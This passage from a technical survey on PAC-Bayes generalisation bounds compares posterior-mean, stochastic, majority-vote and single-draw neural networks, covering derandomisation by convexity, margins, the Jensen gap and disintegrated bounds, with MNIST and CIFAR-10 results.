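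García-Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained the fully connected MNIST architecture in 2025. With the quadratic objective, the stochastic network misclassified 29.2 per cent of the test images and the mean network 14.1 per cent. With the inverted bound, the errors were 19.7 and 11.0 per cent. With the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin objective, in the run mentioned near the start, they were 16.3 and 9.6 per cent.

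When the prior is learned, the mean network and the stochastic network perform almost equally well. In the 24 CIFAR-10 runs that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report, the mean network was better in 16, worse in seven and equal in one, and the difference was never more than one percentage point. For the 15-layer network in the table, the difference was six images out of 10,000.

The choice between the mean network and the vote matters less. The vote was slightly better in 22 of the 24 CIFAR-10 runs and in all three runs of García-Pérez and colleagues, while the mean network was slightly better in 12 of the 16 data-free MNIST runs. The vote's largest advantage was about one point, and the vote needs 100 passes through the network per image, while the mean network needs one.

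Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues noticed that the three predictors performed similarly on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. They suggested that training on CIFAR-10 may find a large region of comparably good solutions, so that noise does little harm. The prior is a more likely reason for the difference, because all their CIFAR-10 runs used learned priors and many of the MNIST runs did not. With a learned prior, the convolutional MNIST network also had similar errors, 1.04 per cent for the stochastic network and 1.05 per cent for the mean network.

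### Why removing the noise usually helps

Training never evaluates the mean network, because each gradient step uses weights with fresh noise added. It is therefore not obvious that the mean network should work at all, let alone better than the stochastic network. It works better because of the curvature of the loss.

Let L(w) be the loss at the mean weights w, and let eᵢ be the noise on weight i, with mean zero and variance sᵢ. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

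L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i and the hᵢⱼ are its second derivatives. Now average over the noise. Every eᵢ averages to zero, so the slopes drop out, even if w is not at the bottom of a valley. For two different weights, the product eᵢeⱼ also averages to zero, because the noise is independent. Only the squares eᵢ² remain, and each averages to sᵢ. Writing hᵢ for the curvature hᵢᵢ along a single weight,

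average loss ≈ L(w) + ½ Σᵢ sᵢhᵢ

The stochastic network's loss therefore exceeds the mean network's loss by half the sum of variance times curvature. This sum is normally positive after training, because gradient descent moves the means towards a minimum of the average loss, and the loss around a minimum curves upwards in most directions.

Noise in one weight adds very little to the average loss, but there are many weights. Suppose 10,000 weights each have curvature 0.02 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each adds 0.000009 to the average loss, and together they add 0.09. With a standard deviation of 0.005, they would add only 0.0025.

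Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, call the loss at the mean minus the average loss the *Jensen gap*. They interpret the same difference with its sign reversed as a measure of how flat the loss is around the mean. If the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss at the mean is never higher than the average loss, however large the noise. A neural network's loss is not convex in the weights, so any advantage of the mean depends on where training ends up.

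#### How much each weight contributes

The formula for the best variance of a weight, derived earlier, says more about the size of the gap. It is s = 1/(1/v + h/c), where v is the prior variance and c is the weight that the training objective puts on one nat. Rearranging it gives

½sh = ½c(1 − s/v)

A weight therefore adds almost nothing to the average loss if it keeps nearly its full prior variance, but about c/2, regardless of its curvature, if training shrinks its variance far below the prior's.

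For the opening experiment, the quadratic objective gives a c of about 0.000018. The rescaled cross-entropy on the test images was 0.0268 for the stochastic network and 0.0137 for the mean network, a difference that corresponds to about 1,400 strongly narrowed weights out of 838,000. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that training found the best variances and that the noise was small enough for the expansion to hold. But it suggests that noise on a small fraction of the weights, or slight narrowing of many, could account for the whole difference.

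In a convolutional MNIST network where every weight started with a standard deviation of 0.05, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that training reduced the noise most in the input and output layers. According to the formula, these are the layers where the loss is most sharply curved relative to the prior.

#### Why a learned prior closes the gap

A learned prior can shrink both factors in the sum, the variances and the curvature. It can shrink the variances because it can be narrow. If the curvature stays the same, reducing every standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.005 divides both the variances and the sum by 100.

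The curvature is also likely to be lower. With two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At p = 0.7 this is 0.21, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. A network that classifies most images confidently is therefore in a flatter part of the loss surface than one that is unsure about many of them.

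#### From the loss to the error rate

The expansion does not apply directly to the error rate, which changes in steps and has no useful curvature. The error rate depends on each image's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network classifies an image correctly if its margin is positive.

Suppose that noise in the weights is equally likely to raise or lower an image's margin from its value in the mean network. An image that the mean network classifies correctly then stays correct in more than half of the draws, and an image that it misclassifies stays wrong in more than half. Noise corrects some mistakes and introduces others, but a good network has far more right answers than wrong ones, so the total number of mistakes rises.

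In the opening experiment, the mean network misclassified 558 of the 10,000 test images, and the stochastic network misclassified 921. If the noise corrected 30 per cent of the 558 errors, it must have introduced errors on about 530 of the 9,442 images that the mean network classified correctly, or 5.6 per cent of them.

The same reasoning explains why the vote and the mean network have similar errors. If most draws agree with the mean network on an image, the vote returns the mean network's answer. The assumption of symmetrical noise holds exactly for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, but only approximately for a deep network.

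### When the mean network is much worse

It is easy to construct a posterior for which the mean network fails. Let the input x be a number between −2 and 2, with all values equally likely, and let the task be to decide whether x is more than 1 away from zero. A network with two hidden units can do this. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With input weights of +1 and −1, output weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the network computes

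f(x) = |x| − 1

which is positive exactly when x is more than 1 away from zero. Swapping the two hidden units gives input weights of −1 and +1, and the network still computes the same function.

A posterior could put half its probability in a narrow bell curve around each of these two networks. Nearly every draw would then classify nearly every input correctly, and so would the majority vote. But the mean of each input weight is zero, so both hidden units of the mean network always output zero. The mean network therefore outputs −1 for every input and is wrong half of the time.

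The certificate can be small even when the mean network fails. If the prior is a standard Gaussian for each of the five weights and the posterior's bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.01, the KL term is about 22 nats and the stochastic network's error is about 0.7 per cent. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the certificate is about 1.6 per cent. This is a valid bound for the stochastic network, but the mean network has an error of 50 per cent. Any theorem that carries a certificate over to the mean network therefore needs a further condition on the posterior or the network.

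Each posterior in the experiments is instead a single Gaussian. To cover both versions of the toy network, a single Gaussian with independent noise would have to be centred near zero and wide enough to reach +1 and −1 for both input weights. In half of its draws, the two input weights would have the same sign, and the network would ignore either all positive or all negative inputs. The stochastic error would be high, so training on the bound would favour one of the two versions. In practice training starts close to one version anyway, because the random initial weights have fixed an order for the hidden units. The problem is more likely to arise when someone trains two networks from different starting points and averages their weights.

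The mean network can still fail when the posterior is a single Gaussian. Take a network for the same task with 600 hidden units, each with an input weight drawn from a standard Gaussian. The output weights are fixed at 1/600 and the bias at −0.4. The average output of a hidden unit on input x is about 0.4|x|, so the sampled networks compute roughly 0.4(|x| − 1) and have an error of about 2.4 per cent. They depend on the noise in the input weights. In the mean network those weights are zero, so it always outputs −0.4 and again has an error of 50 per cent.

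Noise can be fairly large in real networks too. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw the initial weights of the first MNIST layer from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.036, while their prior standard deviations go up to 0.1. The noise on a weight can therefore be larger than the weight itself, and some of the average activity of the hidden units must come from the noise. The mean network lacks this activity but was still more accurate than the stochastic network in every data-free run. The curvature argument does not guarantee this result, because it assumes small noise.

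### What the mean network recovers

In the opening experiment, training on the bound raised the test error by 7.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Testing the mean network instead removes 3.6 of those points. The other 4.1 remain because the KL term kept the means close to their initial values during training, and removing the noise afterwards does not move them.

With a learned prior there is little accuracy left to recover, but ordinary training on nearly all the data still gives slightly lower error. On MNIST, ordinary training had an error of 1.5 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for the mean network in the table. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the errors were 14.1 and 14.7 per cent. Mean networks came closest to ordinary training when the KL penalty was weak. With Bayes by Backprop and a data-free prior, the convolutional MNIST network at the mean weights misclassified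 88 test images, while the ordinary network misclassified 92.

The mean network avoids the accuracy lost to noise, but the certificate still applies only to the stochastic network. Printing the opening experiment's 31.6 per cent bound next to the mean network's 5.6 per cent error wrongly implies that the theorem covers the mean network. It also makes the certificate look looser than it is, because the gap is 26 points for the mean network but 22 for the stochastic one. Without further theory, the only guarantee for the mean network is its test-set bound.

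### Choosing between mean networks by their certificates

A certificate might still help in choosing a mean network if runs with lower certificates also tended to produce better mean networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this with more than 600 runs of a convolutional network on MNIST, using the quadratic objective and a learned Gaussian prior. They varied six settings: the width of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for training both the prior and the posterior. They used only a tenth of the training images, to get a wider range of error rates, but kept the full test set.

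The stochastic network's test error rose clearly with the certificate, and more clearly with the certificate on the error rate than with the one on the cross-entropy. The mean network's test error showed a weaker linear trend. The points were more scattered among runs with high certificates. Choosing the run with the lowest certificate would therefore have been a reasonable way to find a good mean network in this experiment.

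This works less well when the runs use different objectives. The table compares the certificates of two networks from the earlier table with the test errors of their mean networks.

| Objective | MNIST, fully connected, data-free: certificate | Mean network, test error | CIFAR-10, 15 layers, learned prior: certificate | Mean network, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 33.0% | 8.5% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
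| Quadratic | 31.6% | 5.6% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Lambda | 32.8% | 4.3% | 21.2% | 14.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 55.2% | 1.7% | 55.7% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the mean networks by certificate exactly reverses their ranking by test error, although the differences in test error are small. On MNIST, the mean network with the lowest certificate has more than three times the error of the one with the highest certificate.

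In other comparisons, the mean networks come in the same order by certificate as by error. With the quadratic objective and priors learned on half of the CIFAR-10 data, the 9-, 13- and 15-layer networks had certificates of 30.3, 22.6 and 21.7 per cent, and their mean networks had errors of 24.4, 17.9 and 16.6 per cent. The two orders also match for the three objectives that García-Pérez and colleagues compared on MNIST.

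The KL term's weight in training probably explains most of this. If the weight is too high, the posterior stays too close to the prior, and both the certificate and the mean network get worse, as in the uncorrected runs of García-Pérez and colleagues. If the weight is too low, the certificate rises because the KL term is large, but the mean network often improves because the means can move freely. The lowest certificate therefore occurs at a higher KL weight than the lowest mean-network error. The 600 runs all used the same objective, so they differed mainly in how well training worked, which affects the certificate and the mean network in similar ways.

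When runs share a training objective, choosing among them by certificate also keeps the test images out of the search, because the certificate uses only training data. A test-set bound on the chosen mean network then needs no correction, even after a search through hundreds of runs.

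## Guarantees that reach the posterior-mean network

A test-set bound covers the mean network, but it uses up images that could have gone into training. Getting a guarantee from the training images requires derandomising the certificate, which means turning a bound on the stochastic network's risk into a bound on the risk of one fixed network. The network with two hidden units showed that this is impossible without a further assumption. Researchers have tried assuming convexity, linearity, large margins or smoothness.

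### Convex losses

A function is convex if its value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. If the loss is convex in the weights, then by Jensen's inequality the mean network's risk is no higher than the stochastic network's, so the stochastic network's certificate applies unchanged to the mean network.

Linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss meet this condition, but Maurer's theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1. Clipping the cross-entropy makes it non-convex, because a convex function that is bounded above over all possible weights must be constant, so this case needs a PAC-Bayes bound for unbounded losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use one for linear classifiers with a Gaussian prior, and the penalty in their bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.

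The result is a limit on the cross-entropy, which has to be converted into an error rate. When the network misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2. A cross-entropy limit of 0.1 therefore gives an error limit of 0.1/ln 2, or about 14 per cent. The limit also includes the loss that noise adds on the training data, and this added loss need not shrink as the training set grows.

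Neural networks break the convexity assumption. Swapping two hidden units gives a different list of weights with the same loss, and if the loss were convex, the loss halfway between the two lists would be no higher. In the two-unit network, the average cross-entropy is about 0.48 for both lists and 0.81 halfway between them.

### Linear classifiers and the factor of two

The error rate is not convex in the weights, even for a linear classifier. But for a linear classifier with a Gaussian posterior, a symmetry argument gives a bound only a factor of two weaker than the one convexity would give.

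A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the input and returns the class with the highest score. If the mean classifier gets an example wrong, some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. When the weights are drawn from a Gaussian posterior, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is the difference that the mean classifier computes, which is at least zero. A Gaussian variable with a non-negative mean is non-negative at least half of the time, so at least half of the draws also get the example wrong.

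Every mistake of the mean classifier therefore adds at least ½ to the number of mistakes that the stochastic classifier makes on average. Writing R(Q) for the stochastic classifier's risk,

R(mean) ≤ 2 R(Q)

A certificate of 2.8 per cent for a stochastic linear classifier thus gives 5.6 per cent for its mean.

The same limit holds for the majority vote of any classifiers, including deep networks, because when the vote is wrong, at most half of the draws chose the correct class. For linear classifiers with two classes, the mean classifier and the vote are identical, because most draws' scores fall on the same side of zero as the average score. With three or more classes they can differ. Suppose class A always scores 1, while B and C score 0.9 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The mean classifier chooses A, but A has the highest score in only about a quarter of the draws, and B and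 C each have it in about three eighths.

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, show where the factor of two comes from. Take any fixed predictor h. Let a be the stochastic predictor's error rate on the examples that h gets wrong, and b its error rate on those that h gets right. Then R(Q) = a · R(h) + b · (1 − R(h)), and solving for the risk of h gives

R(h) = (R(Q) − b) / (a − b)

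For a vote, a is at least ½ and b is at least 0, so the vote's error is at most 2 R(Q). Leblanc and Germain credit this bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002).

The equation also holds for the mean of a deep network, but a can then be far below ½. Because noise in one layer multiplies noise in the next and ReLU units set negative values to zero, the scores at the mean weights can differ from the average scores of the sampled networks. In the two-unit ReLU example, the stochastic network errs on 0.7 per cent of inputs and the mean network on half, so a is at most 1.4 per cent.

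Estimating a from the training data does not solve the problem. Leblanc and Germain prove a PAC-Bayes bound for a, but it applies only to a predictor chosen before seeing the data, which excludes a trained mean network. The bound also divides the KL term by the number of mistakes h makes, not the number of examples. In the opening experiment, this would mean dividing roughly 8,300 nats by 3,300 mistakes. Even if the stochastic network had erred on 70 per cent of the images h misclassified, the bound would guarantee only that a is above about 1.2 per cent.

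### Paying with a margin

Most derandomisation arguments for deep networks use the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. If noise in the weights changes margins only slightly, a network that classifies an image correctly by a wide margin will still classify it correctly after the noise is added. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the general form of the argument. If the mean network misclassifies an input, most noisy networks must have a margin below γ/2 on it, and if a noisy network has a margin below γ/2, the mean network's margin must be below γ.

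Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, applied this pattern to ReLU networks. They add Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network and require that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They then discard the draws that violate this condition. This removes at most half of the probability, so the KL term of the restricted posterior is at most 2(KL + 1), where KL is the term before the restriction.

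Every remaining network has all its scores within γ/4 of the mean network's, so the difference between any two scores changes by less than γ/2. If the mean network misclassifies an input, each of these networks has a margin below γ/2 there. The PAC-Bayes theorem limits how often that happens on new data, given how often it happens on the training data. On the training data, it can happen only where the mean network's own margin is below γ. The result is

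R(mean) ≤ r_γ(mean) + 4 √[ (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ]

where r_γ(mean) is the share of training examples that the mean network classifies with a margin of γ or less.

The constants are crude. With the 5,144 nats and 55,000 images of the 2017 network, the square root alone adds 122 percentage points. Applying Maurer's bound to the restricted posterior would give an error bound of 17 per cent if every remaining network classified every training image with a margin above γ/2. But the 2017 noise would not satisfy the rule, because it only had to keep the average training error low, while the rule requires noise that leaves every score nearly unchanged on every possible input at once.

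#### How little noise the argument allows

Neyshabur and colleagues measure each weight matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a network with d weight matrices and inputs of length at most B, they prove that noise matrices U₁, …, U_d change the output by at most

e · B · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖ · ( ‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖ )

provided that each ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d. Each layer stretches the error that it receives and adds some of its own. The noise makes a layer's stretching factor larger by at most 1 + 1/d, and d such factors multiply to at most e.

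Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a matrix with h rows and columns has a spectral norm of roughly σ√h, up to a logarithm. After rescaling the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which doesn't change what a ReLU network computes, the rule holds for

σ = γ / ( 42 d B β^(d−1) √(h ln(4dh)) )

The prior is a Gaussian of the same width centred on zero, so the KL term is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2σ². To choose the prior width, Neyshabur and colleagues take a union bound over a grid of values for β, as Dziugaite and Roy did for the prior variance.

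For a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, this formula gives a KL term of about 127 million nats, or more than 2,100 for each of 60,000 training images. This assumes that the weight matrices are as favourable as possible and that the margin is Bβ^d, about the largest such a network can reach. Real networks have smaller margins and less favourable weights, so their KL term is larger.

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's computed bounds are much tighter than theirs, and that their own bound cannot be expected to improve on the VC bound unless the weight matrices have special structure, such as many similar hidden units. Bartlett and co-authors later published a bound that is always at least as good as theirs. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) questions whether derandomised margin bounds have any benefit, since Rademacher complexity, which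 measures how well a class of predictors can fit random signs, gives finer bounds for deterministic predictors.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, criticise earlier bounds for using equal noise on every weight and relying on spectral norms. They choose the noise according to how sensitive the output is to each weight, and obtain bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones. They still require the noise to change every score by less than γ/4 on every input.

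#### Noise on typical inputs

A spectral norm measures how much a layer can amplify its worst input, and the product of spectral norms assumes that every layer receives its worst input at the same time. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, instead ask how far noise moves the output on a given input. They can measure this directly on the training data, but they cannot assume that the result holds on new data, because that is part of what the bound has to establish.

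Their solution is to carry the property over one layer at a time. For each layer they state conditions under which noise does little harm: the layer's outputs are not too large, no hidden unit is close to switching on or off, and the layer does not react too strongly to changes in earlier layers. If the conditions for the earlier layers hold on an input, noise barely changes the quantities in the next condition. A PAC-Bayes argument then shows that the next condition, which holds on the training data, also holds on most new data. The guarantee for the original network is

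R(mean) ≤ r_γ(mean) + a term of order D √( ‖W − Z‖² / (σ²n) )

where D is the number of layers, ‖W − Z‖ is the distance of the trained weights from their initial values, and σ is the largest noise that the conditions allow.

On MNIST networks with 40 units per layer, most of the quantities that determine σ lay between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D in proportion to 1.57^D. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached 1,000 to 100,000 and grew as 2.15^D. But σ also depends on how close any hidden unit comes to switching between active and inactive on a training image, and this distance can be arbitrarily small. It made the bound orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, except for very deep networks. With 28 layers, the bound was smaller than the earlier ones but still far too large to limit the error rate.

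Nagarajan and Kolter also recalculated their bound, ignoring either the 5 per cent of training images with the units closest to switching or the half of the units in each layer closest to switching. Either change would improve the bound by orders of magnitude, but neither version is a valid guarantee. They attribute the problem to the conditions they chose rather than to the general method.

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, avoid the worst-case stretching factor in another way. For any one input, a ReLU network acts like a network with no ReLU units that contains only the active connections, and the effect of noise on such a network is easier to control. Leaving out constants, their bound for smooth networks is

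R(mean) ≤ r_γ(mean) + KL/(2n) + c₀ exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ))

and for ReLU networks the required margin is somewhat larger. They choose the width of the noise on each weight from the curvature of the loss. A weight whose curvature is below the threshold 1/σ², where σ is the prior's standard deviation, adds to the KL term only if it moves away from its initial value. In their experiments only a few weights exceeded the threshold.

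The last term covers the chance that noise changes a margin by a large amount. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that this term does not shrink as n grows. Banerjee and colleagues checked that the KL-based part of the bound falls with more training data and rises with the share of random labels, but they did not try to make the bound's value small.

#### When margins give useful numbers

Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, identify the essential condition as concentration of the random predictions around some value. The deterministic predictor can then return that value, and the margin only has to cover how far the random predictions vary around it. Their results cover linear classifiers, deep ReLU networks, and one-hidden-layer networks with the unusual erf activation.

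The deterministic erf network suits this approach because its score is already the average prediction of many random sign networks. If a unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum, and its weights carry Gaussian noise, its average output is exactly erf of a rescaled version of the noise-free sum.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues give an explicit version of the resulting bound, which shows how much depends on the margin. Let V be the largest output weight and K the number of hidden units, so that no score can exceed VK. In the right side of the small-kl bound, the main term is

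(17 ln n / n) · (2VK/γ)² · [ ‖U − U⁰‖²/(2K) + ln 2 · ‖V‖²/(V²K) ]

where ‖U − U⁰‖ is the distance that the hidden weights have moved from their initial values and ‖V‖² is the sum of the squared output weights. Suppose that there are ten classes and 60,000 examples, that all output weights have the same size and that the hidden weights have not moved at all. If every training example has a margin above half of VK, the certificate is about 29 per cent. If the margins are only above a tenth of VK, the term is 8.6 nats per example and the certificate exceeds 99.9 per cent.

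These bounds are therefore useful only when the margins are close to the largest possible, which is realistic for votes of many simple classifiers. *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers* (Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj, 2022) reports state-of-the-art guarantees for such votes on several classification tasks. When a network's predictions are too scattered, Biggs and Guedj remove the noise from only some layers. This let them evaluate networks with one hidden layer on more complex datasets, but the certified network is still partly stochastic.

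### The Jensen gap

The margin arguments limit how far a noisy network can differ from the mean network. Lemire Paquin and colleagues (June 2026) start from an exact identity, and margins play no part in it. With R for the risk and r for the training loss as before, and R(Q) and r(Q) for the stochastic network,

R(mean) = r(mean) + [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + { [ R(mean) − R(Q) ] − [ r(mean) − r(Q) ] }

This always holds because the terms on the right cancel to give the left side. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the square bracket that follows r(mean). The curly bracket is the exact correction for moving from the stochastic network to the mean network. It is the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training data, so it measures how well the effect of removing the noise generalises.

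Removing the noise leaves the gap between training loss and risk unchanged if it lowers both by the same amount. In the opening experiment, it lowered the rescaled cross-entropy on the test images by 0.013. If it lowered the training loss by a similar amount, the mean network would have had almost the same gap as the stochastic network.

The identity also gives the right result for the two-unit example. The mean network has the same error rate on training and new data, so the added term is about zero, and the bound is roughly 50 per cent because it includes the mean network's own training error.

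#### Bounding the price

The curly bracket contains R(mean), the very quantity that one wants to bound. One could estimate it on held-out images, but those images would give a simpler and tighter test-set bound on the mean network. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead bound it for all possible means at once, by bounding the Rademacher complexity of the Jensen gaps. Their conditions are:

- The loss changes at a rate of at most ℓ as the scores change, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β.
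- The network's scores are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU units but allows smooth ones such as erf.
- The posterior adds Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ to every weight, and its mean lies within a distance ρ of zero that one fixes in advance.
- The Jensen gap on any example is at most σ²B in size.

Then, with high probability, the price is at most

2c · (ρσ/√n) · √(β²J + ℓ²H) + 8σ²B · √(2 ln(8/δ)/n)

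where c is a constant that can be set to √π. J measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the weights (their first derivatives), and H measures how quickly that response changes (their second derivatives). Both describe how flat the network is around its weights. For a linear classifier H is zero.

A small noise level σ keeps this penalty small but increases the KL term. Every added term shrinks as n grows, unlike the last term in Banerjee and colleagues' bound.

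#### What the numbers look like

For linear classifiers, Lemire Paquin and colleagues compare their bound with a standard Rademacher bound, using a smooth loss that is never below the zero-one loss. Their bound is tighter when the weights are of moderate size, and the two are about equal when the weights are large. On MNIST, the version with the inverted small-kl bound was tighter over the whole range they tested.

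Their bound can be tighter than the Rademacher bound and still be vacuous. With ten classes, 60,000 examples, inputs of length 1, weights of total length 10 and σ at 0.35, the square-root form of their bound adds about 1.96 to the training loss, and the Rademacher bound adds 2.59. Both are vacuous, because a limit on the loss constrains the error rate only if it is below 1. If the training loss were zero, the inverted form would lower the limit to just under 0.9.

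For networks with one hidden layer of erf units, trained on MNIST, the bound of Lemire Paquin and colleagues and the margin bound of Biggs and Guedj both equalled 100 per cent. To compare the two, Lemire Paquin and colleagues had to calculate them as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion training examples. They also replaced the largest possible values of J and H with the largest ones they saw during training, which makes their own bound look better than is strictly justified.

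In this comparison, doubling the number of hidden units multiplied the margin bound by about 1.7 and the paper's own bound by about 1.2 at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.05, the factors were about 1.4 and 1.3. Both bounds rose as the networks grew, although the test error fell slightly, but the paper's bound rose more slowly.

J and H were more useful for training than for certification. Lemire Paquin and colleagues added a penalty based on them to the training loss of an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.8 per cent to between 81.2 and 81.7 per cent, depending on how precisely they estimated it. The gain suggests that this kind of flatness helps generalisation, even though the theorem that contains it gives no usable limit on the error.

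### Deep networks today

None of these arguments gives a tight certificate for a deep posterior-mean network today. A learned prior greatly tightens the bound for the stochastic network, but it does not make the margin-based bound tight. In the network with two hidden layers of 600 units, suppose every spectral norm is 2, a typical value according to Nagarajan and Kolter. Even with the largest possible margins, the argument of Neyshabur and colleagues allows noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. If training on the second half of the data then moves the weights by a total distance of 0.1, the KL term is about 106,000 nats, or 3.5 for each of the 30,000 images left for the certificate.

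If the weights do not move, the KL term is zero and the noise can be arbitrarily small. But the guarantee is then a test-set bound on the prior's mean network, with an unnecessary margin requirement.

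## Guarantees for one sampled network or for a majority vote

The posterior-mean network is hard to certify because a random draw from the posterior never produces it. A practitioner who wants a deterministic predictor can instead draw one network and keep it, or take a majority vote over many draws. PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for both more easily than for the posterior-mean network.

### Certifying a single draw

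The KL term is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from the posterior Q, where P is the prior. A *disintegrated* bound drops the averaging and uses the value for the one network drawn. Catoni, and separately Blanchard and Fleuret, proved the first such bounds in 2007, and Rivasplata and co-authors proved a general version in 2020. With the small kl it reads

kl(r(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ [ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

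where r(h) is the training error of the drawn network and R(h) is its risk.

The proof is shorter than the one for the stochastic network. Maurer's result bounds the average of exp(n · kl) by 2√n when the training set is random and the network is drawn from the prior. If the network is drawn from the posterior instead, the same bound holds after multiplying exp(n · kl) by P(h)/Q(h). Applying Markov's inequality and taking logarithms then gives the theorem.

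Here Markov's inequality applies to the training set and the draw together, so δ limits the probability of failure over both. If δ is 0.05 and a researcher repeats the whole procedure with a fresh training set and one fresh draw each time, the bound fails in at most 5 per cent of the repetitions. The guarantee for a particular training set is weaker. It implies only that, for at least 78 per cent of training sets, the bound fails for no more than about 22 per cent of the draws.

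The bound also no longer holds for all posteriors at once, so the rule that turns data into a posterior has to be fixed in advance. Someone who trains 600 times and keeps the run with the lowest certificate needs a union bound over all 600 runs, which adds only ln 600, or 6.4 nats. The same applies to drawing several networks and keeping the best one.

### The log ratio and the Rényi divergence

Suppose every weight has the same variance σ² under the prior and the posterior. Let v be the prior's centre, w the posterior's centre and w + ε the drawn weights. Then

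ln(Q(h)/P(h)) = ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²) + ε · (w − v)/σ²

The first part is the KL term. The second part depends on the draw and has mean zero and standard deviation √(2 KL). This standard deviation is about 32 nats in the running example, which has 10,000 examples, a training error of 2 per cent and a KL term of 500 nats. A draw one standard deviation above the mean raises the certificate from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent. One sampled network therefore gets almost the same certificate as the stochastic network.

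A single draw also has about the same error as the stochastic network, whose error is the average over all draws. Keeping one draw makes the predictor deterministic but leaves the noise in its weights. In the opening experiment, a typical draw would misclassify about 9 per cent of the test images, while the mean network misclassified 5.6 per cent.

The formula does not certify the mean network, even though setting ε to zero gives a finite number, the KL term itself. The theorem covers a network drawn at random, and the mean was not drawn that way. With a million weights and σ² at 0.001, a typical draw lies at a distance of about 32 from the mean, and almost no draw lies much closer.

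Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replaced the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, which compares the two whole distributions:

D_α(Q ‖ P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln( average over h from P of (Q(h)/P(h))^α )

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1. At α = 2, with equal variances, it is ‖w − v‖²/σ², exactly twice the KL term. The constants in the bound are also about 8 nats larger when δ is 0.05. In the running example, the bound is 15.2 per cent.

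For a given posterior, the Rényi version is usually looser, but it has an advantage in training because the Rényi divergence does not involve ε. The gradient of the log ratio contains the noise term ε/σ², which is redrawn at every step and grows as σ shrinks. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) notes the same high variance but keeps the log ratio, because the ratio depends only on the sampled predictor and the data. It uses the ratio to derive a bound that accepts any measure of complexity.

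### How a drawn network compares with the stochastic one

Viallard and colleagues tested these bounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks for the first two and a 20-layer residual network for the third. They trained the prior on half of the data and saved the network after every pass, which gave 10 candidate priors on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. They used the other half to choose the best candidate, with a union bound to account for the choice, and then to train the posterior by minimising the bound, updating only the means. They drew 400 networks from each posterior and averaged the certificates.

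For comparison, they computed the ordinary PAC-Bayes certificate of the stochastic network, using the posterior that they had trained on the Rényi bound.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Variance σ² | One draw, log ratio | One draw, Rényi | Stochastic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 10.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 25.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
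| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 68.8% | 30.2% | 36.8% |

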